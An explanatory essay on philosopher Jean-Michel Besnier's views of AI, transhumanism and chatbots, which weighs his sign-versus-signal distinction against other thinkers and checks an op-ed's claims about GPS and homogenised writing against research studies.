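# Jean-Michel Besnier on artificial intelligence and generative AI

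## Who is Jean-Michel Besnier, and where has he spoken about AI?

Jean-Michel Besnier (born 1950) is a French philosopher of technology and professor emeritus at Sorbonne Université in Paris. He writes and speaks about how new technologies affect people's idea of the human being, with artificial intelligence (AI) as one of his main examples. He worries more about people than about machines, because he thinks people who deal with automatic systems all day end up behaving like them. He is not the billionaire of the same name, an heir to the dairy group Lactalis.

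Besnier spent much of his career among engineers and scientists. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Jean-Michel Besnier*, the fullest account of his posts, he taught at the University of Technology of Compiègne from 1988 to 2001, first as a lecturer and then as a professor. He headed its department of technology and human sciences for three years. He also belonged for about twenty years to CREA, a laboratory for applied epistemology (the study of knowledge) run jointly by the École polytechnique and the CNRS, France's national research organisation. He directed a research team called "Contemporary Rationalities" and a master's degree in publishing and knowledge management at the Sorbonne. From July 2009 to April 2011 he was scientific director for science and society in the research directorate of the French ministry of higher education and research.

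Besnier has a doctorate in political science. IRCAM, the Paris music research institute, describes his subject as the impact of science and technology on "representations and imaginations" in its short biography, *Jean-Michel Besnier*. He described his task similarly at the start of *L’avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l’humain* (Besnier, 2023), a talk at the Institut Diderot, a Paris think tank. He said he would make no forecasts and would discuss the fantasies and speculations that innovations give rise to. So when he talks about machines overtaking humanity, he is mostly talking about a belief and its effects, and showing that the event is unlikely does not refute him. When he explains how ChatGPT works, however, he is making a technical claim that readers can check.

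### The books

Sources give three dates for *Demain les posthumains* ("Tomorrow, the Posthumans"), the book in which Besnier took up these questions. La Vie des idées (2018), a French review site, cites a 2009 Hachette edition. Polytechnique Insights gives Fayard, 2010, and the foreword to the Institut Diderot talk gives Fayard, 2012. The library record for Besnier's *Demain les posthumains* (2010) lists a Fayard volume printed in 2010 and again in 2012, and does not call it a first edition. A paperback, Besnier's *Demain les posthumains* (2012), came out under the Pluriel imprint with the same 208 pages. The dates are consistent if Hachette published the book in 2009 and Fayard reissued it the following year. Only one citation supports 2009, but it is the better date for the first edition because a reviewer is unlikely to have invented an earlier publisher.

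In the subtitle, Besnier asks whether the future still needs us. He considers the prospect that humanity will be replaced by creatures of its own making, part machine and part organism. According to La Vie des idées, he interprets the hope for such a future as a return of gnostic dualism. In the 2023 talk, he explained that the gnostics, religious sects of the first centuries of Christianity, believed that a clumsy or malevolent maker had botched the Creation and that it had to be done again. He sees the same disgust with being born, ageing and dying in those who now expect technology to remake it.

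*L'Homme simplifié* ("Simplified Man", Fayard, 2012) is closer to everyday life. Its subtitle, "the star-key syndrome", refers to the telephone key that automated menus tell callers to press. The caller has to obey an abstract instruction, and the exchange leaves no room for intelligence. Much of what Besnier later said about AI extends this example. *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* ("Do Robots Make Love?", 2016) is a dialogue between Besnier and Laurent Alexandre on transhumanism.

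### The vocabulary

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. It reached the general public in 2022, when the image generator Midjourney opened to everyone in the spring and ChatGPT followed in the autumn, according to *L’intelligence artificielle n’est pas une question technologique* (2024), a piece in 1024, the French computing society's bulletin. ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer requests and carry out tasks. Researchers first developed the large models for translation, according to Delahaye's *Derrière les modèles massifs de langage* (2024). The three books predate ChatGPT, as do the interviews Besnier gave in 2017 and 2019, which discuss AI in search engines, trading programs and medical sensors.

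Transhumanism is a movement to enhance human beings beyond their present limits with technology. Besnier stresses the prefix "trans" because transhumanists look for signs of a transition from the present human being to an augmented one. He calls a report submitted to the American government in 2003 their breviary. It predicted the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science (NBIC). In *AI, Transhumanism, Post-Humanity*, an interview with the English-language trade magazine DirectIndustry e-magazine, he distinguished "soft" transhumanists, many of them French, who hope for longer lives open to everyone, from "hard" ones, mostly American, who want to rebuild the body with electronics and new genes.

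Besnier uses "posthumanism" in two senses. One is the expectation that something else will succeed humanity, which he associates with philosophers, science-fiction writers and visionaries. The other is a system of values that would replace humanism. He encountered this second sense in 1999, in a lecture by the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who argued that humanism had grown out of books and letters exchanged among the literate and could not survive once these lost their central place in culture. Besnier admits that the line between transhumanism and posthumanism is not self-evident. For him, transhumanists become posthumanists when they push technology to excess in the hope that something other than humanity will come out of the chaos.

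The Singularity is the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and events become unpredictable. Lambert (2009), in *La version française de l'imaginaire posthumain*, traces the idea to the writer Vernor Vinge and its later popularity to the futurologist Ray Kurzweil. Lambert defines the Singularity as the point when machines become powerful enough to surpass humans and succeed them, while Besnier, in the 2019 interview, defines it as the point when AI "becomes self-aware" and fully autonomous. A machine might outdo people at every task without being aware of anything, so an argument that machines lack consciousness counts against Besnier's version of the Singularity but not Lambert's.

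### The quarrel with Laurent Alexandre

Besnier has debated many times in public with Alexandre, a surgeon and essayist who wrote *La mort de la mort* ("The Death of Death"). In their joint prologue to *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?*, Alexandre and Besnier (2016) report that these debates left their disagreement as deep as ever. They found two points in common, a belief in reasoned argument and the conviction that technique is neither good nor bad in itself.

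The first chapter is about whether we should improve the human species, and Alexandre begins with blindness. He says that age-related damage to the retina will affect one French person in three, and that implants, stem cells and gene therapy could treat it. Besnier does not want to do without these treatments, but he objects to the maxim that whatever engineers can do is worth doing, whatever the ethical harm. He credits the maxim to the physicist Dennis Gabor and considers it a dogma among political and industrial decision-makers. He is not against technology, and in the same chapter he dismisses the Amish ideal as folklore. His own model is the myth of Prometheus as Plato tells it in the *Protagoras*. Fire and the crafts were not enough to keep humans alive together, so Zeus also sent them the art of politics. Besnier takes this to mean language, which people use to deliberate about what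 to do with their tools.

Alexandre replies that the line between repairing and augmenting people will disappear. He asks whether anyone in 2080 will imprison blind people for wanting an artificial retina that sees better than a natural one, and adds that a vaccinated person is already augmented. Besnier took up the same issue at the Institut Diderot in 2023, when a doctor in the audience pointed to his own glasses, stents and hip prosthesis. Besnier answered that these are repairs, because they restore a native capacity and keep the wearer within the norms of the species. Augmentation, he said, would mean new faculties, such as going without sleep for days or using bat genes to navigate by echo.

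The distinction works well enough for those examples but less well for vaccines, which give a healthy person new protection. Besnier could say that immunity is a native capacity that the vaccine only trains, but then a drug that trained memory would also count as repair. He partly concedes this when he remarks that medicine increasingly uses a deficiency as the occasion to impose an augmentation.

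Alexandre's other main argument is about competition. He reports that only 13% of the French approve of intervening on the foetus to raise children's IQ, compared with 38% of Indians and 39% of Chinese. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that selecting embryos could add 60 points to a country's average IQ within decades, and concludes that countries practising such eugenics would soon dominate. Besnier answers that this worship of IQ belongs to another age and rests on a very narrow idea of intelligence. He may well be right, but this does not answer Alexandre's argument, because even a narrow ability can help a country win wars and markets, and a country that chooses not to cultivate it still has to live alongside those that do.

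The phrase "chimpanzees of the future" applies the same argument to AI. As Besnier reported in 2023, Alexandre thinks we must either board the train of artificial intelligence or stay on the platform and become to the others what chimpanzees are to us. Besnier turns the phrase against its author's side, arguing that if some people are to end up as chimpanzees, we should fight the split between them and the well-off. He also regards talk of an unstoppable train as part of the ideology, an excuse for having lost confidence in human beings.

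In the 2019 interview, Besnier himself came very close to the belief in inevitability that he objects to in others. He described technology as following an "endogenous logic" and said that AI would go on improving even if everybody declared it harmful. He and Alexandre may therefore agree about technology's momentum and disagree mainly about whether anyone should be glad of it.

### What he has said about AI, and when

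Besnier's statements on AI are scattered, and some are better evidence of his views than others. Labroux-Satabin (2017) interviewed him for the Catholic weekly La Vie about intelligence, memory and the star-key syndrome. The accessible text is a Portuguese translation by André Langer, which a Brazilian Jesuit university's institute published a month after the original, so it is a fair guide to his argument but not to his exact words. *Intelligence artificielle*, which Besnier wrote with the mathematician Philippe Besse and the journalist Juliette Duquesne, appeared on the website of the newspaper La Croix on 14 May 2024. The three warn that constant dealings with machines may turn people into machines.

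| Date | Outlet and form | Whose words | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (Fayard 2010, Pluriel 2012) | Book, *Demain les posthumains* | Besnier alone | French |
| 2012 | Book, *L'Homme simplifié* | Besnier alone | French |
| 2016 (pocket edition 2024) | Book, Alexandre and Besnier | Joint prologue, then each under his own name | French |
| 12 January 2017 | Interview in La Vie, Labroux-Satabin | Besnier alone | Portuguese translation |
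| 23 May 2019 | Interview, DirectIndustry e-magazine | Besnier alone | English |
| May 2023 (publication) | Institut Diderot talk with questions, Besnier | Besnier alone | French |
| 14 May 2024 | Op-ed in La Croix, Besnier and colleagues | Co-signed with Besse and Duquesne | French |

The views in co-signed texts may not all originate with Besnier. The idea that people grow machine-like through contact with machines can safely be attributed to him, because he had put it forward alone in 2017. The op-ed's complaints about the European AI regulation and the pollution caused by data centres do not appear in his solo interviews or in the 2023 talk. He signed the op-ed, but nothing shows that he would have raised these complaints himself.

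The joint texts seem to contradict each other on whether technology is neutral. According to the 2016 prologue, everything depends on how people use technology, while the op-ed lists the belief that it is neutral among society's mistakes. Besnier may have changed his mind, but more probably the prologue records what two opponents could agree on. In January 2017, within about a year of the book, he was already telling La Vie that people are free to use a mere tool or not, and that AI takes this choice away.

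The known record since ChatGPT's arrival consists only of the talk, the op-ed and a pocket edition of the 2016 book. The prepared part of the talk does not mention ChatGPT. His best-known distinction on the subject, between signs that invite a reply and signals that trigger a behaviour, comes from two answers to the audience. He was thinking aloud about a product that had been public for some months, and he prefaced his account of how it works with "as far as I know". The op-ed of May 2024 is the latest known dated text on AI under his name. He may have said more since on the radio or in the press, and his views may have changed.

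## Why does he say that chatbots do not really use language?

Besnier thinks that chatbots only produce signals, while language consists of signs. He introduced the distinction at the Institut Diderot in reply to Claude Habib, an emeritus professor at Sorbonne-Nouvelle. Habib had noticed that engineers accept a good deal of mystery in their algorithms but not in people, whom they treat as stimulus-response systems. Besnier agreed, and said that digital culture reduces language to a system of signals. He added that some would like us to believe that chatbots use signs.

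Besnier explained later in the discussion that a sign is a message that invites another message. When he speaks, his listener takes his signs as an invitation to reply with more signs. A signal is also a message, but it calls for a behaviour. For example, a driver stops at a red light and can't negotiate with it. If a police officer waves the driver down at the same crossing, the driver can ask what has happened and perhaps talk his way through.

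He then applies this to ChatGPT. The program has stored a vast number of words and sentences and turned them into signals that have to trigger responses to requests. Given one word, it works out which word will probably follow. The resulting chain of words gives an impression of intelligence but comes from a statistical calculation. Besnier says that words which once opened a dialogue now trigger a behaviour. By this he means the machine's own behaviour of joining words together so that people think there is meaning.

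Suppose someone types that she has a free weekend in May and asks where to go. The program splits her request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If r is her request and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

P(w₁, …, wₙ | r) = P(w₁ | r) × P(w₂ | r, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | r, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

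Each word in a chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far, which is why the reply can stay on the subject of May weekends for several paragraphs. Besnier's description of one word calling for another wrongly suggests that the program works in pairs. Suppose the reply ends by asking the user whether she prefers the sea or the mountains, and she types that she prefers the mountains. On Besnier's account, her original request was a trigger and the chatbot's question was the end of a computed chain, but she still responded to the question as people respond to signs.

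### What he means by intelligence

In the same answer to Habib, Besnier said that AI leaves out a form of intelligence that nobody talks about, the capacity to resist automatisms. An automatism is a reaction that follows a stimulus without reflection, and an intelligent being can hold back even its instincts. He thinks machines also lack two other capacities. One is the symbolic function, which lets people step back from events and carry on an inner dialogue. He calls its loss desymbolisation. The other is the capacity to do things that serve no purpose, such as writing poetry. In his view, digital culture, with its insistence on efficiency and profit, defeats all three.

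Besnier is partly arguing against the American psychologist B. F. Skinner. In his prepared talk, he had described Skinner's novel *Walden 2*, about a small society that runs entirely on stimulus and response. He had linked it to the wish to get rid of language because language feeds conflict. Without language, such a society would have only signals.

He had approached the subject historically in his 2017 interview with Labroux-Satabin. For a long time people took intelligence to be a faculty of the soul, so making an artificial one meant breathing a soul into a machine, with light or electricity, as in *Frankenstein*. In the eighteenth century Julien Offray de La Mettrie asked whether matter might produce the soul, which opened the way to AI as engineers now understand it. In Descartes's time people still thought of intelligence as content, consisting of knowledge and ideas. With AI, people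 dropped the content and came to define intelligence by operations. Besnier considered this a simplification. He said intelligence cannot be reduced to solving problems, and cited the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, including verbal, musical and behavioural ones.

Besnier's appeal to Gardner is less convincing now, because a machine might learn any ability on a list, and generative AI already produces both prose and music. It is harder to show that a machine has the capacities Besnier named in 2023, because they concern a person's attitude to his own reactions and purposes. They are also a demanding standard for people, who offer many greetings and condolences without reflecting.

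### The 2002 essay

Besnier was suspicious of talk without meaning long before ChatGPT. *La société de l'information ou la religion de l'insignifiance* (Besnier, 2002), the text of a talk he gave in Lausanne in November 2001, criticised the enthusiasm for the Internet. He contrasted connection with comprehension, and syntax (how symbols combine) with semantics (what they mean), and complained that the Internet's admirers cared about connection and syntax. He did not draw the distinction between sign and signal in that text. In the "religion of insignificance" of the title, people look for contact more than for a message. He called this the apotheosis of the phatic, talk that only keeps a channel open.

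In the essay, Besnier compares the Internet to Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible arrangement of twenty-five symbols, so that a sensible passage is almost a miracle. The comparison does not fit chatbots, because training makes nonsense improbable. Two other passages apply better. In one, he argues that meaning gives someone a direction or a reason to believe, so any question about meaning leads back to a subject, the "I" who is looking for it. In the other, he says that connectionism, an approach in cognitive science that models the mind as a network of simple units, opened the way to showing how mere interconnection could generate meaning. ChatGPT runs on a very large network of this kind. Besnier presents connectionism as one more attempt to do without the subject, but he gives no argument that it had to fail.

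He ended with a line from Michel Foucault, "What does it matter who is speaking?", and remarked that it could just as well have opened his own reflections on the religion of insignificance. Later, in *L'incommunication comme résistance*, Besnier (2019) argued that trying to use technology to make everything continuous produces a loss of structure. This fits the later idea that a sign needs two parties with some distance between them.

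### Comte-Sponville's objection

The philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who directs the Institut Diderot and chaired the discussion, raised the best objection. He said that the magazine *Challenges* had asked him for an article on ChatGPT and that he had asked ChatGPT to write it. The result was very flat but not idiotic. He thought the editors would have liked the first sentence and found the rest uninspired, but would not have suspected that he had lost his mind. He then gave ChatGPT his wife's age and tastes and asked for a love poem for her, which was no masterpiece but not absurd either. According to Besnier, ChatGPT works only with signals. Comte-Sponville said that it can neither read nor write, since there is no consciousness behind it, but that "it does the job".

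Comte-Sponville therefore grants that nobody is there. What disturbs him is how little difference this makes to the page.

Besnier replied with the account of signs, red lights and word statistics given above. He also said that ChatGPT was perhaps the way to test whether his opposition is valid. This was candid, but he did not say what result would count against it. His reply also explains how the article came about but not why it came out so well, which is what surprised the man he was answering.

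Besnier could have given a better reply. Comte-Sponville would have signed the article, and his wife would have taken the poem as coming from him and addressed any answer to him. ChatGPT supplied the words, but he would have turned them into signs by sending them. Besnier could also have pointed out that the program wrote the poem because someone requested it, just as it would have written a recipe. Whether writing serves no purpose depends on why somebody writes, so a poem made to order does not show that the machine can do something that serves no purpose.

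### What the distinction rests on

Besnier distinguishes signs from signals by the response they call for. By this definition, a chatbot's sentences are signs, because people answer them with more sentences. People also often send each other signals, such as a shouted "Stop!" or a sergeant's order, so output alone does not distinguish a chatbot from a human speaker.

Seventy years earlier, the linguist Benveniste drew nearly the same line between people and bees in *Animal Communication and Human Language*, which Besnier does not cite. A bee that has found food within about a hundred metres of the hive dances in circles. For food further away, it dances a figure of eight, whose tempo gives the distance and whose axis gives the direction. Benveniste observed that the dance makes the other bees fly to the spot but calls for no reply, and he concluded that "it is not a language but a signal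 code". His other reasons were that the dance is always about food, that it does not break up into elements that combine freely, and that no bee passes on a message it has merely received. Each bee flies to the food before reporting what it has found.

A chatbot differs from the bees on all these points. It answers on almost any subject, in words that combine freely, and it makes messages out of other messages. Its output passes all of Benveniste's tests for language except the requirement of a voice, which would also exclude the sign languages of the deaf. But one of his contrasts helps Besnier, because a bee reports only what it has found itself, while a program that has learned only from text relies entirely on secondhand reports.

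Perhaps, then, the problem is how the machine produces its words. Besnier seems to argue this when he says that the behaviour triggered is the machine's own. The program, no longer the user, then receives the signal and reacts to words by adding another. This argument works only if a calculation of probabilities can never amount to meaning, a premise he does not state.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols, and so gives correct answers to questions in Chinese without understanding the language. He concluded that manipulating symbols is not understanding. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* makes a related argument about grounding, the link between a word and the thing it is about. It argues that language models pass a text-only Turing test "by cheating", because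 they draw on an enormous stock of texts by people whose own words are grounded, and that only a robot that could sense things and act on them could ground words for itself. This argument is stronger than Besnier's because it identifies what language models lack and what would supply it. But it differs somewhat from his. In 2017 he described roboticists giving machines basic sensory and motor functions to build on, and he still objected that AI had impoverished the idea of intelligence.

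He most probably means that a chatbot's words have no speaker. His explanation of the sign begins with "when I emit a message", and in 2002 he had already tied meaning to a subject. This reading fits the example of the red light, which nobody can talk to. It also fits old books, because a writer such as Montaigne meant what he wrote, even though he can no longer reply.

If this is the right reading, ChatGPT cannot test the distinction, because no article or poem, however good or bad, would show whether a speaker was present. Besnier cannot hold both that ChatGPT tests the distinction and that no performance could refute it.

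Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, reject the search for a speaker. They argue that those who dismiss chatbots and those who see real minds in them both assume a contrast between how things appear and how they really are. They trace this contrast to Plato, whose Socrates complains in the *Phaedrus* that writing speaks as if it had intelligence but knows nothing of what it says. Besnier relies on the same contrast when he says that ChatGPT gives an impression of intelligence. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel propose to do without it. They point out that a dictionary defines words only through other words, and they take meaning to come from relations among signs and from the work of readers. In their view, a chatbot's text needs only other texts and their contexts to make sense.

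Besnier says that the sign calls for the sign, by which he means that one person answers another. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel similarly say that signs refer to other signs, but their point is that a word gets its meaning from other words. They even use the Foucault line with which Besnier closed his 2002 essay. He quotes it as a symptom, and they use it to think about texts that have no identifiable author.

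Coeckelbergh and Gunkel explain better than Besnier does why the editors of *Challenges* could have read Comte-Sponville's article without difficulty. Their account works less well for a love poem or an apology. Someone who receives an apology wants to know whether anybody is sorry, and she can't settle that by interpreting the text. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel insist that their position does not mean "anything goes", because people negotiate standards of truth and meaning together, and they want developers to build chatbots that respond to other people's needs and values. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't help the recipient of an apology find out whether anybody is sorry.

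In *Ne dites plus LLM*, Lakel (2025), another French writer, calls the models the core of "artificial discursive agents". He considers their capacity to reason and converse undeniable, but grants that they have no direct experience of the human world whose texts they model. He proposes to judge them as producers of discourse, through public tests that they could fail. He goes further than Besnier, who suggested a test without designing one, by trying to say what a test would involve.

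### What the account leaves out in 2026

Besnier described the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it by reinforcement. The model produces whole answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. OpenAI had done this with ChatGPT before he spoke. This stage matters more for the models of 2026, which are also trained on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

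Such a model still chooses its tokens by probability, but the probabilities now depend both on which words people tend to write after which others and on which continuations led to good results. Besnier could use this to support his view, since the term "reinforcement" comes from the psychology of conditioning and a system that learns from rewards would fit the society described in *Walden 2*. But he could no longer explain a good answer by the statistics of existing sentences alone.

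Models also work as agents that run programs, read the results and choose the next step. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents running its model Claude worked together for 11 days and rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They proved 30,300 theorems along the way. Much of what an agent writes is commands, and a command to a computer is a signal in Besnier's strictest sense. But agents that divide up work can also send each other questions and wait for answers. If a sign is a message that calls for another message, these machines exchange signs with no human involved. Besnier would hardly accept this, which is another reason to think that his definition of a sign needs to include a speaker.

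### A proof without a reader

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, helps separate what Besnier says about performance from what he says about meaning. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. It consists of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

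When Besnier says that ChatGPT joins words together so that people think there is meaning, he is partly making a claim about performance. Plausible sentences can look like a proof to a reader, but a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the rules, and several independent checkers accepted this proof. If Besnier means that such systems can only imitate the results of reasoning, he is wrong. This does not refute his 2017 remark that intelligence is more than solving problems, because that remark did not predict which problems machines would solve.

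The Lean and Mathlib communities applied four criteria, and computers could settle three of them: that the files compile, that the theorem they prove matches the standard Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the checkers find the proof valid. The fourth was that this standard statement really expresses the hypothesis. Judging that required understanding what the hypothesis means, so the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the statement.

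Mathematicians knew that the result was correct before they had a readable account of why. Rubinstein was writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Besnier's complaint in 2002 about syntax running ahead of semantics fits this situation better than it fits an ordinary chat. But readers' difficulty in following the proof is evidence about the readers, and it does not show that the machine understood nothing.

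The mathematics also bears on Besnier's idea of resistance to automatisms. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt at the hypothesis, in which Claude failed to prove it but found a different result by accident. Claude was sceptical of the result at first and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Holding back from a new conclusion in this way looks very much like the conduct Besnier admires. He could answer that Claude's caution comes from training, but so does a mathematician's, so he needs another reason to call one intelligence and the other an automatism. The reason available to him is that a mathematician is a subject and a program is not, but he did not argue for the claim about programs in either 2002 or 2023.

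## What does he think AI does to the way people speak, think and learn?

Besnier thinks people who deal with machines all day come to resemble them. In the La Croix op-ed, he and his colleagues treat this as a more immediate danger than machines taking control. They think debates about when machines will overtake humans distract people from it. They see daily proof of it in shops and public services, where customers struggle to talk with a computer.

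The three write that people communicate with digital interfaces so often that their own language grows poorer. They also describe how developers build an AI system. Developers gather records of the past, which are always incomplete, and sort, clean, code and label them. Then they train an algorithm to find the strongest statistical relations and neglect the others. Suppose a bank uses such a system to assess a loan application from a woman who left a salaried job at fifty to restore church organs. Few people in the records have done anything like it, so the system assesses her by whatever she has in common with other applicants. The three conclude that heavy use of such models erodes each person's singularity and pushes everyone towards a standard. By "singularity" they mean what makes a person unique, not the Singularity of the transhumanists. They add that dependence on machines affects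 the brain, and give satellite navigation as an example.

They contrast all this with human conversation, where much of what we understand comes from a "dialogue of bodies". But that contrast would also count against books and letters, which involve no such dialogue, and Besnier regrets that people read less.

### From the star key to the chatbot

Besnier made this claim long before ChatGPT. In *L'Homme simplifié* he applied it to callers who have to obey a telephone menu, and in his 2017 interview with Labroux-Satabin he extended it to search engines. He said search engines lead people from link to link and away from reflection, until they scan pages instead of reading them. He also said machines both extend and weaken memory, because remembering takes reflection, and people only have to react to material a machine has already processed.

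He also said that a neurobiologist would explain the effect by the fact that dealing with a machine activates the same brain areas as automatisms do. He named no study. Even if he is right about the brain areas, automatisms often free people to think. For example, a typist who no longer has to look for the keys can think about what she is writing.

In *Individu et platitude*, an undated essay that cites a July 2010 magazine, Besnier argues that communication technologies lead people to see themselves as mere senders and receivers of information. He says people care less about what the information means than about how widely it spreads. Anyone could replace such a person, whom he compares to one neuron in a planetary brain that keeps working when the neuron dies. He asks why someone like that should feel responsible for anything.

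By 2023 Besnier was calling this kind of loss desymbolisation. He blamed it on a digital culture that keeps prompting people to react, so that their inner life declines and they lose the symbols that tie them to one another. He gave no example, but the ready-made replies on a phone would be one. A man writes to a friend that his father has died, her phone suggests "So sorry to hear that", and she sends this polite reply without having to think about him or his father.

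Some people want humans to become more like machines, which Besnier fears. He recalled a transhumanist meeting in Paris where an American speaker (he thought it was James Hughes) said we would gain a lot by becoming more like machines and meeting their requirements. A woman objected that we are not robots and have consciousness. "Alas!" the speaker answered, and told her that consciousness had become an obstacle to get rid of. In the same talk, Besnier described what the philosopher Günther Anders called the malaise of singularity: people regret being unique because, unlike factory products, they can't be replaced with another copy when they die. Anders had met a dying man who asked whether someone could preserve him like tinned fruit.

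Chatbots make part of the argument out of date. The caller in *L'Homme simplifié* had to fit his request to the menu, but someone writing to a chatbot can ramble, misspell words and change her mind halfway, and the program will usually interpret her request correctly. If speech grows poorer because people adapt to rigid interfaces, better chatbots should reduce the problem. The op-ed was prompted by the success of ChatGPT, but its three signatories complain about rigid interfaces without discussing this difference.

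Besnier could reply that the new problem is how easy it is to talk to a chatbot. In *Individu et platitude* he speaks warmly of the personalists, followers of the philosopher Emmanuel Mounier in the 1930s, who wanted to protect a space where people take the risk of speaking without a script. A chatbot never takes offence or walks away, so its user runs no such risk. This is a better argument than the one about poor language, though it does not hold for everyone. In the same essay he quotes Susan Conza, who has a mild form of autism and runs a small firm called Asperger Informatik. She says that ambiguity unsettles people like her and that they are far more at ease with email than on the telephone. Besnier takes this as a warning about humanity submitting to the binary simplifications of computing. But Conza was describing a relief, because email made it easier for her to communicate with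 people.

### The London taxi drivers

The only scientific evidence in the op-ed concerns the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Besnier and colleagues say several studies showed that London taxi drivers who use a map have a more developed hippocampus than those who use GPS, and that scientists have seen GPS use shrink the hippocampus over time. None of the three papers in their footnote compares taxi drivers who use maps with those who use GPS, and none tracks anyone's hippocampus over time.

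In *Wayfinding With a GPS-Based Mobile Navigation System*, Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) studied people's behaviour, not their brains. Three groups walked six routes, one with a GPS device, one with a paper map and one after a guide had shown them the way. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than both other groups, and drew less accurate sketch maps than the people who had followed a guide.

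In *Hippocampal and Prefrontal Processing of Network Topology to Simulate the Future* (2017), Javadi and colleagues scanned 24 volunteers as they navigated through films of Soho, London, whose streets they had already learned. When the volunteers had to find their own way, activity in the hippocampus followed changes in the number of streets open to them. Activity did not follow these changes when they only followed instructions, as drivers do with a satnav. This fits Besnier's contrast between thinking and reacting, but the difference in activity during the task does not show that the hippocampus shrinks.

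Brunec and colleagues (2019) come closest to the op-ed's claim in *Cognitive Mapping Style Relates to Posterior-Anterior Hippocampal Volume Ratio*, because they measured the size of the hippocampus. In two samples of young adults, those who said they navigated by a mental map had a larger rear hippocampus relative to the front. The researchers took these measurements at only one point in time, so the difference in the brain may have come first and made people more inclined to use mental maps.

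Brunec and colleagues mention London taxi drivers as background, which may be where the mistake arose. In the famous work on these drivers, the neuroscientist Eleanor Maguire and her colleagues reported in 2000 that the rear of the hippocampus was larger in licensed drivers than in other people. In 2011 Woollett and Maguire reported that it had grown in trainees who qualified, which required memorising the city's streets, but not in those who failed. These studies are good evidence that learning a city changes the brain, but they did not examine GPS use.

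Later research partly supports the op-ed. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they navigated unaided. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of them, and the ones who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. That is a very small sample, and the researchers measured memory, not the size of the hippocampus, so the claim about shrinkage is still unsupported.

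The op-ed's sentence is therefore wrong as it stands. It would be reasonable to say that people who rely on GPS learn less about where they are and may get worse at finding their way. But losing a skill doesn't make them machines, just as a passenger who never drives doesn't become a machine because she hasn't learned the route.

### Do people write more alike?

The claim that statistical models favour the frequent over the singular has better support. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell mainly into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Reinforcement training has improved models' mathematics, but it evidently has not made their answers to this question original.

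Uniform output changes people only if they adopt it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about subjects from their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions as they typed. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans in both content and style. This is very close to the standardisation the op-ed describes.

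A writer can gain from AI even as writing overall becomes more uniform. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them take ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with these ideas as more creative on average, but those stories also resembled one another more. Besnier treats the loss of singularity as a harm to each person. If each writer's own story gets better, no writer has a personal reason to stop using AI, which makes the problem harder to solve than he suggests.

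These writers all had the machine's suggestions to draw on, so the experiments do not show whether they would keep writing that way without them. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied speech in a very large collection of recorded academic talks and podcasts. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often. Some of the lecturers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, but this is less likely in a conversational podcast. Of all this research, the study comes closest to showing that people pick up a machine's habits and keep them when they talk to each other. It does not show that their language is getting poorer, since speakers have always borrowed words.

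### Essays and exams

Besnier has made no known statement on whether pupils should write with ChatGPT or what schools should do about it. The op-ed mentions teaching only in a list of fields where algorithms risk making errors and discriminating. But his 2017 remark that machines excuse people from reflecting applies to schoolwork, and researchers have begun to test the idea.

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab, ran the best-known of these experiments in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They divided 54 adults into three equal groups, who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2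 of 18 in each of the other groups. The gap narrowed in later sessions. The ChatGPT group's essays were also more alike.

In a fourth session, 18 of the participants came back and switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote alone showed weaker connectivity than people who had written alone from the start. This result sounds most like lasting harm, but only nine people made that switch. They were also writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the others had already practised, so lack of practice could explain the difference.

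The quotation test supports Besnier better than the electrode readings do, because a person who cannot recall a sentence of her own essay has probably not thought much about it. But this does not show that her inner life has declined. Desymbolisation would have to show up over years and outside the laboratory, and Besnier has not said how anyone would recognise it.

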